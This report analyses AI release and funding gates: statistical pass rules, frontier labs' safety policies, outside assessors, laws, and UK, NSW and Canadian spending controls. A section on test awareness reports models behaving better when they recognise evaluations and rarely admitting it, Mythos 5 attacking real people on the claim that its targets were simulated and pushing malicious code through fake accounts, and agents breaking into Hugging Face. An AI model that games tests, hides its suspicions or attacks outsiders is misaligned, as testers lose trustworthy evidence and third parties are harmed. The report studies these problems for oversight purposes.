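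Bhardwaj has a separate rule for comparing a new version with the old one. The new version fails if its pass rate has dropped by an amount that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes only if the test shows no significant drop and included enough cases that it probably would have shown one. Without this second condition, a team could get almost any version approved by testing it on five cases.

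The release decision combines the verdicts from all the scenarios. One failure blocks the release. If every scenario passes and the tests have covered enough of the agent's tools and possible actions, the release goes ahead automatically. Otherwise a person reviews it. The software reports the need for review to the company's release tools with a separate code. A team can choose to treat that code as a warning, in which case an inconclusive result has much the same effect as a pass.

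Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on five models, but they provide little evidence about whether the rule catches bad releases. In the experiment that compared testing methods, every model passed every time, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. Sequential testing stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, but the reduction would be smaller for a system near the threshold. Another method, which compares patterns such as tool use and answer length, detected changes in behaviour with a probability that Bhardwaj reports as 86% in one place and 79% in another. Nobody established that those changes made the agents worse, and Bhardwaj was still preparing experiments with deliberately damaged agents.

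*AGO AI Quality Gate* provides a better test of a three-outcome rule. Its designers, at an Italian consulting firm, added a fourth outcome, "not evaluable", for cases without any measurements. Missing evidence can lead to a review but never to a release. To compare a new version B with the current version A, the gate calculates a regression risk:

$$\rho = P(p_B < p_A - \delta \mid \text{data})$$

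Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true pass rates and $\delta$ is the smallest drop that matters, normally three percentage points. The calculation starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. By default, the gate blocks the new version if $\rho$ is at least 0.8, sends it to a person if $\rho$ is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and otherwise releases it. A stricter setting lowers the threshold for sending a version to a person to 0.4.

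The designers tested the strict version against a simple rule in 1,000 simulated comparisons for each situation. The simple rule releases a new version of the AI system unless its observed pass rate is more than three percentage points lower.

| True change in pass rate | Cases | Simple rule releases | Strict setting releases | Strict setting sends to a person | Strict setting blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
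| 5 points worse | 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 47.3% | 19.7% |
| 5 points worse | 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 20 | 59.7% | 51.4% | 38.3% | 10.3% |
| None | 200 | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 20 | 76.7% | 71.5% | 24.4% | 4.1% |
| 5 points better | 200 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The strict setting released fewer of the worse versions at every sample size, but the gain was modest. Even with 200 cases, it automatically released more than a fifth of them. The default setting released 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse versions, depending on the sample size, which is about as many as the simple rule released. The two perform similarly because the calculated risk reaches 0.5 at roughly the point where the observed pass rate has fallen by three points, which is also where the simple rule stops releases. Adding a third outcome therefore doesn't prevent many false passes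 unless the organisation also sends more of the doubtful results to it.

The simulation also doesn't cover what happens after a person takes over. With 20 cases, reviewers would receive nearly half of the worse versions and more than a third of the unchanged ones, with only the same 20 results to judge each by. The gate's rules should specify what reviewers can do next, such as order more tests or confine the system to a pilot. Otherwise reviewers will settle inconclusive results by informal sign-off.

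### Deriving a threshold from a tolerated level of harm

For ordinary harms, a team can work out the threshold from the damage it is willing to accept. Suppose the phone company expects 100,000 refund requests a month, averaging $25, and will tolerate $5,000 a month in wrong refunds. That allows 200 wrong refunds, or 0.2% of requests, and the company would need about 1,500 trials without a wrong refund to show that the rate was lower. A safeguard that limits the damage can replace much of this testing. If the company capped refunds so that the average fell to $5, it could tolerate a rate of 1% and would need only 300 such trials.

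Other industries set such limits for deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US rule that aircraft failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators generally have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

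Koessler and colleagues propose three steps for applying this to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. First, a company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, for example how far a model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack. Next, analysts map the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to that harm. Finally, they set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and identify safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.

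The steps are hard to carry out. Nobody could demonstrate the aviation limit by test flights alone, since that would take about three billion hours without such a failure, but engineers can combine the known failure rates of individual parts. There is little comparable data for a frontier model. Its contribution to a biological attack depends on how many people would try, how much the model would help them and how well society could respond. If an estimate multiplies three such quantities and each could be off by a factor of ten, the result could be a thousand times too high or too low. The analysts may also have missed an entire path to harm.

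Developers can't run hundreds of trials of a real attack, so they test for abilities that an attacker would need, such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and infer the danger from the results. Anthropic has found that even the narrower question of whether a model has reached a capability threshold can be hard to answer.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk limits to help set them. They found that companies tended to set these thresholds by asking whether an ability could cause great harm, without estimating how likely that harm was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example when attackers have no access to the model. A common risk limit would also reveal inconsistencies, such as accepting far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

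They also argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. I think this is right, but as they acknowledge, the company can still lower its estimate of the risk instead.

Changing an estimate attracts less attention than changing a published limit, because outsiders rarely see the assumptions behind the estimate. Somebody still has to weigh the possible harm against the model's benefits and the cost of safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do this.

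### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests, it will fail only about 1% of trials. Its chance of completing 100 trials without a failure rises from 0.6% to 37%. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

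The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-deployment test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

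The 96% figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it behaved differently in those runs. A model that wondered whether it was being tested just as often during real work, and acted the same either way, would pose no special problem for testers. They need to know whether the model can tell tests from real use and whether its behaviour changes when it does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore examined how well four models could distinguish the two, and also tested whether the models would sabotage safety research.

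Testers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. There is also some evidence that such beliefs affect behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour.

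This makes improved scores hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because they were better trained or because they were aware of the test.

A release gate should not excuse a failure because the model suspected a test, though the same suspicion is a good reason to discount a pass. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They advise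 evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, wants outside testers to have access to a model's internal workings, to look for awareness that the model doesn't express and try to counteract it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes relying more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. A model in a staged release is doing real work, so the results depend less on how realistic the tests were, but the first users are exposed to any fault the tests missed.

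## What do the leading AI companies' written rules require, and who decides?

Developers of frontier models write most of their release rules themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that have published such rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs, and Anthropic has done so eight times.

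| Company | Document | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 2.0 (October 2024), 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025), 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025), 3.1 (April 2026) |

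To compare the current rules, suppose each company has trained a model that can coach a science graduate through making a known biological weapon, and wants to sell access to the model.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones.

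OpenAI's rules apply to any deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company has not already dealt with. This includes every frontier model meant for outside users, an agent that only employees will use if it is a big enough advance, and a major change to an approved model, such as publishing its weights. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the rules apply.

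To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. They begin with automated tests, each of which has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They may add slower work, such as laboratory studies. Staff put the automated results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group also considers other evidence, including how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't decide the outcome. The group then concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs more study.

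The example model would probably count as High. Staff would then write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, stronger safeguards or a narrower release, or it can ask for more testing.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, since the framework explicitly gives the group no power to "filibuster". A board committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

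For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact them. In an update on GPT-5.6, for instance, OpenAI reported that neither model covered had reached the High threshold for self-improvement. It tested the models' capabilities at maximum reasoning effort but ran other safety tests at the lowest setting, which most users get.

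The safeguards also depend on the category. High cyber ability requires protection against misbehavior by the model itself when OpenAI uses it widely in-house, while High self-improvement ability requires only tighter security. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the 2025 text does not specify them. Their absence became a pressing problem in August 2026, when OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cyberattacks.

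### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has four capability thresholds. The first covers people with a basic technical education making known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers a well-funded team making new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth covers automated research.

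Anthropic defines the last threshold most exactly. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI has plausibly caused much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if developers had been increasing effective computing power ninefold each year, they would have to increase it 81-fold ($9 \times 9$) in a year.

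The example model crosses the threshold for known weapons. At that threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters that catch dangerous requests and continual testing for ways around them. For the industry as a whole, the policy says a developer should make a strong argument that small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. It no longer promises to hold back alone at the higher thresholds, arguing that less careful developers would then set the pace.

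The main document is the Risk Report. Anthropic's experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve it together, deciding whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

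Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with every model. It also publishes a separate analysis if a newly released model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A model that is a smaller advance can reach customers months before a Risk Report covers it. The scaling officer is responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, but the policy sets no separate threshold for those decisions. Compared with OpenAI's rules, this is closer to a regular inspection of the company than to a gate for each model.

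Anthropic publishes a redacted version of each report and acknowledges each redaction. At least 200 employees see the full text. Outside review is required only if the Trust requests it, or if a report covers a model at the automated research threshold and is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions. The Trust must approve the reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the review can arrive after the decision.

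### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. To reach the level for biological and similar weapons, a model must give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional expected harm. Version 3.1 added a lower, "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. The framework doesn't quantify either kind of harm, whereas OpenAI's defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

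Staff assess a new frontier model before its first external deployment. Later versions need another full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasoning. The company sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to avoid a surprise between assessments. An alert normally leads to more safeguards, but if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may change the alert threshold instead.

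For the example model, staff would build and test safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. Then "the appropriate governance function" would decide. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't identify that function, name anyone who advises it or give anyone the power to overrule it. The same function can let a small group of trusted testers use a model without the assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary of that name, considers the latest version an improvement overall but finds the one-paragraph governance section thin.

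Google DeepMind also promises less disclosure. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform government authorities where this would help. The framework does not commit the company to publishing a report on each model.

### Where judgement enters

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or designate | Chief executive and scaling officer | Unnamed "governance function" |
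| Check from above | Board may reverse | Board and Trust must approve if comparisons with rivals play a major role | None specified |
| If rivals have weaker safeguards | May lower its own, on conditions | May cite this, with higher approval | May count this when accepting risk |
| Changes to the rules | Same route as a release decision | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review them |

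The largest gap in all three documents is the lack of a clear limit on how much risk may remain. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, Google DeepMind wants the risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic recommends a strong argument. A reader can't tell from any of these which result would stop a release. OpenAI does promise to choose a measure and a required level for each safeguard. The measure might be how much effort expert testers need to get past a filter, or how quickly staff fix a newly found weakness. But OpenAI chooses the levels for each deployment, and the framework offers these measures only as examples.

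A published number can still be a weak standard. xAI's August 2025 risk framework required its models to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to be dishonest. Anyone with the results can check whether a model met that limit, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

Competition can also change standards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition requires little if the other developer's safeguards are very weak. If safeguards could be scored out of 10 and a rival released a model with a 2, a company at 8 could drop to 3 and still satisfy it. Only the condition about overall risk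 could then prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff can count a rival's equally capable but less well protected model as a reason why releasing their own adds little risk. Anthropic may argue along the same lines, but its report must then describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what the company did to press for regulation. Google DeepMind's framework has no such conditions.

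Anthropic has also made promises that become stricter when it has less competition. If it has clear evidence that it alone is close to a model at the automated research threshold, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under its 2025 framework, Meta stops developing a model at the highest risk level, which a model reaches if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that a model no more dangerous than a rival's doesn't reach that level.

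A company can also change its rules when they become inconvenient. OpenAI's chief executive can approve an amendment in the same way as a release, subject to the board. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then announced a revision and disclosed the evidence about Astra in the same statement. Constantin (2026) reported the two together in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A revision is needed to specify the missing safeguards, but it could also relax the limit just as a model reaches it.

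Anthropic logs its changes and publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, which makes the changes easier to judge. Version 2.2 loosened the rules by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of people Anthropic's security had to withstand, while version 3.2 tightened them by letting the Trust demand outside reviews. Other changes only clarify wording. Anthropic (2026) explains that readers of version 3.0 couldn't tell whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI's abilities or researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified abilities.

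### Do the rules guarantee any safeguards?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices. They sorted its provisions by whether they demand, encourage, allow or refuse an action, and compared its scope with a catalogue of AI risks. They found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous capabilities.

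The text supports much of the title's claim. OpenAI selects the safeguards, its advisory group judges whether they are sufficient, and the chief executive may accept the remaining risk. But the title is a little too strong, because OpenAI lists security practices in an appendix that it "will require" for High models, such as multi-factor authentication, though it describes the appendix's contents as illustrative.

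*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, mainly criticizes OpenAI for never fixing how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The biology threshold is also imprecise, because a model could meet it by helping 0.01% of novices or all of them. The commentary also questions whether testing can show that a model is trustworthy, since a scheming model could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. Still, it describes the 2025 version as better than the original in several ways. The new version covers risks from internal use, and it promises outside evaluation only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. The commentary calls this promise weaker but more honest than the earlier one of independent audits, which it says OpenAI ignored.

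Anthropic makes a detailed case for flexibility in its policy's change log. The policy originally required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, Anthropic decided that this ability, at the specified level, didn't justify those safeguards and should lead to further tests instead. A rigid rule would have kept the costly safeguards anyway. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because they could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

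Judgement can also make a decision more cautious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, describes treating models as over a threshold when staff had no direct evidence that the models had crossed it but couldn't rule it out.

These are good reasons to let experts choose tests and interpret the results, but weaker reasons to let the person responsible for the company's commercial success decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could update its tests every month and still commit in advance to a maximum level of remaining risk, or give someone else a veto.

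### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI had also agreed to independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that California sued the company the same week over alleged losses of control.

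| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
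| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo announced. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

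Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the US public broadcaster NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Limits on talking to employees matter because an employee may know about a problem nobody thought to put in the files.

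A more basic limit for release decisions, as thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce may come closest in a follow-up planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to give it information on how test results affect release decisions. The assessors' work can inform those decisions or embarrass the company afterwards, but the announced terms give no assessor the power to stop a release.

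### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards instead of setting a threshold that models must pass, so a company with modest rules can comply more easily than one with demanding rules.

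Companies can also choose which promises to put in the document that SB 53 requires. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework sets out practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. A company that breaks a promise found only in its voluntary policy therefore does not automatically breach SB 53's duty to follow its framework.

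New York's legislature went further in 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

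The EU comes closer to requiring a threshold, though companies that sign its voluntary Code of Practice set and apply that threshold themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by following the code. Signatories must define in advance what risk they will accept, and may proceed with a model only if they find its risk acceptable. Under OpenAI's version, the company must add safeguards before releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high. It must also write down why it considers a released model's risks acceptable and what could foreseeably change that. OpenAI has defined three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation.

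Three proposals in the US Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that none had become law as of December 4. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

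## How are gates tied to funding?

At a funding gate, someone decides whether to release the money or computing power for a project's next stage. Cooper saw each gate as partly an investment decision, because an organisation that pays for a project in stages can stop it before spending most of the money.

### What a gate is worth

Suppose a company is considering an AI system. A pilot would cost $1 million and the full build another $9 million. The system has a 30% chance of success, which would bring in $20 million, and otherwise it brings in nothing. If the company commits all $10 million at the start, its average result, in millions of dollars, is

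$$0.3 \times 20 - 10 = -4$$

Now suppose the company pays only for the pilot, and the pilot shows for certain whether the system will work. The company then builds it only in the 30% of cases where it will succeed:

$$0.3 \times (20 - 9) - 1 = 2.3$$

Real pilots can give wrong results. If the gate wrongly passes 20% of the systems that will fail, the company builds a system that fails 14% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.2$). Each failure costs $9 million, so the expected loss from these failures is $1.26 million and the project is worth about $1.0 million.

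Managers may also overrule the gate, which correctly stops the project 56% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.8$). If they overrule half of those stops, the company builds a failing project in another 28% of cases. This adds an average cost of $2.52 million, and the project then loses about $1.5 million on average.

| How the company funds the project | Chance of paying for a full build that fails | Average result |
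|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 70% | −$4.0 million |
| In stages, with a perfect gate | 0% | +$2.3 million |
| In stages, with a gate that passes 20% of failures | 14% | +$1.0 million |
| The same gate, with half of its correct stops overruled | 42% | −$1.5 million |

In the last case, the company would do better not to run the pilot. Even with a perfectly accurate pilot, it would lose about $0.9 million on average if managers ignored half of the stops. With the imperfect gate, managers can overrule about one correct stop in five before the exercise starts to lose money.

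The gate also has to come early. After the pilot, the company would still have to spend $9 million for a chance to earn $20 million, so it should continue only if the chance of success is above 45%. If the review came after the company had spent $8 million, with $2 million left to spend, any chance above 10% would justify finishing. A late gate should therefore pass many doubtful projects, because most of the money it could have saved has already been spent. Passing them for this reason is different from escalation of commitment, in which people keep backing a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening, because late reviews rarely stop projects in either case.

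A gate is worth less when most projects are sound. With a 90% chance of success, funding everything at once would earn $8 million on average. A gate that caught every failure would add $0.9 million, but wrongly stopping one good project in ten would lose slightly more than that, even before counting the cost of delays.

These sums include only the company's own gains and losses. If a failed system would also harm the public, the gate is worth more than the sums show.

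### The UK's spending controls

The UK government ran a funding gate for digital projects from 2010 until March 2026. Under *Digital and technology spend control version 6*, departments needed approval before committing money above set thresholds. Approval depended on a review of the project's risks and its compliance with government standards.

Harrison and Bond (2018), in *We’re improving the digital and IT spend controls process*, said the Government Digital Service, which ran the spend controls, had helped save over £1 billion in five years. This was the service's own figure, and it covered all of its work with departments, not just the controls.

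HM Treasury's *Office for Value for Money* (2025) gives a less flattering record. The digital service received about 2,400 cases between January and October 2025 and approved around 1,900 of them (79%) without conditions, including 757 in a day or less. HM Treasury attributes the quick approvals to checks that departments had already made. The Cabinet Office had a similar control on contractors paid more than £1,000 a day, and in 2024 it approved all 246 requests.

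A gate with a high approval rate can still be useful, because departments may repair or drop weak proposals when they know someone will examine them. The figures don't include those proposals. Any direct effect the digital gate had on decisions was in the other 500 or so cases.

Tying funding to approval gates can delay projects. HMRC, the tax authority, had eight linked programmes to modernise its systems, which together faced up to 40 central approval and assurance points. One programme had to wait at least two months after negotiating with a supplier before it could award the contract. At the housing ministry, 94% of activity needed Treasury approval in 2023–24, which often added six weeks or more. HM Treasury found no evidence that this extra control added value. It was arguing for reform and presumably chose examples that supported its case, but here it was also criticising its own approvals.

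The government removed the digital controls on 1 April 2026. According to the *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), departments now approve most of their own digital spending. They must list plans that will cost more than £5 million over their lifetime in a shared pipeline, so that central staff can see them and offer advice. HM Treasury still has to approve spending above a department's delegated limit, along with anything "novel, contentious or repercussive". An unusual AI project might therefore need Treasury approval, while a routine one would go through only its own department's process. The playbook warns that teams may think they no longer need any assurance.

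The government is also experimenting with funding in stages. The *Performance review of digital spend* recommended trying new funding models that give projects money faster in exchange for showing progress on agreed measures. The Government Digital Service built these models into its approval system in April 2026, according to its *Changing how we fund digital work*.

A pilot can lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its results. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* describes the UK government ending AI pilots to concentrate on replacing old systems. Funders have to compare a project with everything else the money could buy, so they may end a pilot that has met all its criteria.

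### New South Wales and the Australian federal budget

In New South Wales, the source and size of a project's funding affect how closely the state checks its AI. Under Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), an agency answers 16 questions about a system. The answers produce a risk level and a list of further checks, such as a privacy assessment. The agency must repeat this process if the system's features, data or purpose change. Projects that have budgets above A$5 million or receive money from the Digital Restart Fund get extra central oversight to confirm that the agency has done all this.

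New South Wales set up the Digital Restart Fund by law in 2020, and Digital NSW (2025) describes its funding as iterative and incremental. For example, according to Digital NSW's *Digital Restart Fund* (2024), one programme to collect data on transport assets used part of its first payment to prepare its request for the second. The programme's published status report lists "yes" for four questions, on objectives, schedule, budget and benefits, but an outsider could not tell from those answers whether the programme deserved its second payment.

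Agencies must send systems rated high or critical risk to a committee of independent experts and public servants. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* says that the committee only advises and that agencies keep full authority to decide. The committee still seems to have had some influence. The dozen assessments it passed in its first year all needed changes first, according to Brookes in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework*.

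One of the committee's early cases was a system that checks roadside photographs for unworn seatbelts. The AI only filters the images, and at least three people review a possible offence before the state issues a fine. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) presents this as a good example of building safeguards into a design, though Transport for NSW may have planned them before the committee saw the project.

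The auditors also examined 15 AI projects at ten agencies that were heavy users of AI or had the most to gain from it. Agencies had applied the framework to 13 of them. The other two had started before the framework existed, but the agencies still need to assess them because the framework covers a system's whole life. Four of the 15 projects had no cyber risk assessment.

This is a fairly good result, but the sample was small, and four of the ten agencies register only AI systems that have been through the framework, so nobody could use their registers to find systems that haven't.

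Most of the ten agencies did not centrally track their AI spending or set budgets for it, which weakens a gate that depends on budget size. Suppliers increasingly charge by use, so a small project's costs could pass A$5 million without anyone noticing that it now needs more oversight.

iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk* reports that Revenue NSW, which collects debts for the state, had not revisited its risk assessments for an automated system that handles garnishee orders since 2023. These orders take money directly from a debtor's bank account or wages.

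Staff can also start using a tool without asking anyone for money or approval. People at the New South Wales Housing Development Authority used an unauthorised AI tool to help prepare reports. Reviewers checked 72 of them and found no errors, according to iTnews' *NSW Housing Development Authority largely cleared on shadow AI use*.

The evidence of projects missing a funding gate is clearer in Australia's federal government. Under rules introduced in 2021, the Digital Transformation Agency must assess digital proposals before the cabinet considers them (iTnews' *DTA, cabinet put extra focus on agency tech projects*). But the agency reviewed only 61% of proposals before the 2024 Budget, and about 10% still hadn't completed the process almost seven weeks later (InnovationAus' *Digital proposals reaching Cabinet without DTA review* (2024)). These figures cover all digital projects, not just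 AI. Missing a review at this stage is expensive because nearly all the money is still unspent.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's gate depends on the possible effect of a decision rather than the size of a budget. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before putting an automated decision system into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the requirements increase with the level. For example, systems at level II or above need a peer review.

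The Government of Canada's draft guide *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* sets out who must approve a system at each impact level. Level I systems would need no approval, and Levels II and III would go to a government-wide technology board. Only Level IV systems, those with the greatest possible impact, would also need specific authority from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending.

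Departments must publish the assessment before launch and update it when the system's function or scope changes. Publication is a useful check because the department that wants the system also answers the questions. Outsiders can see how the department described its system and object if the answers look too generous.

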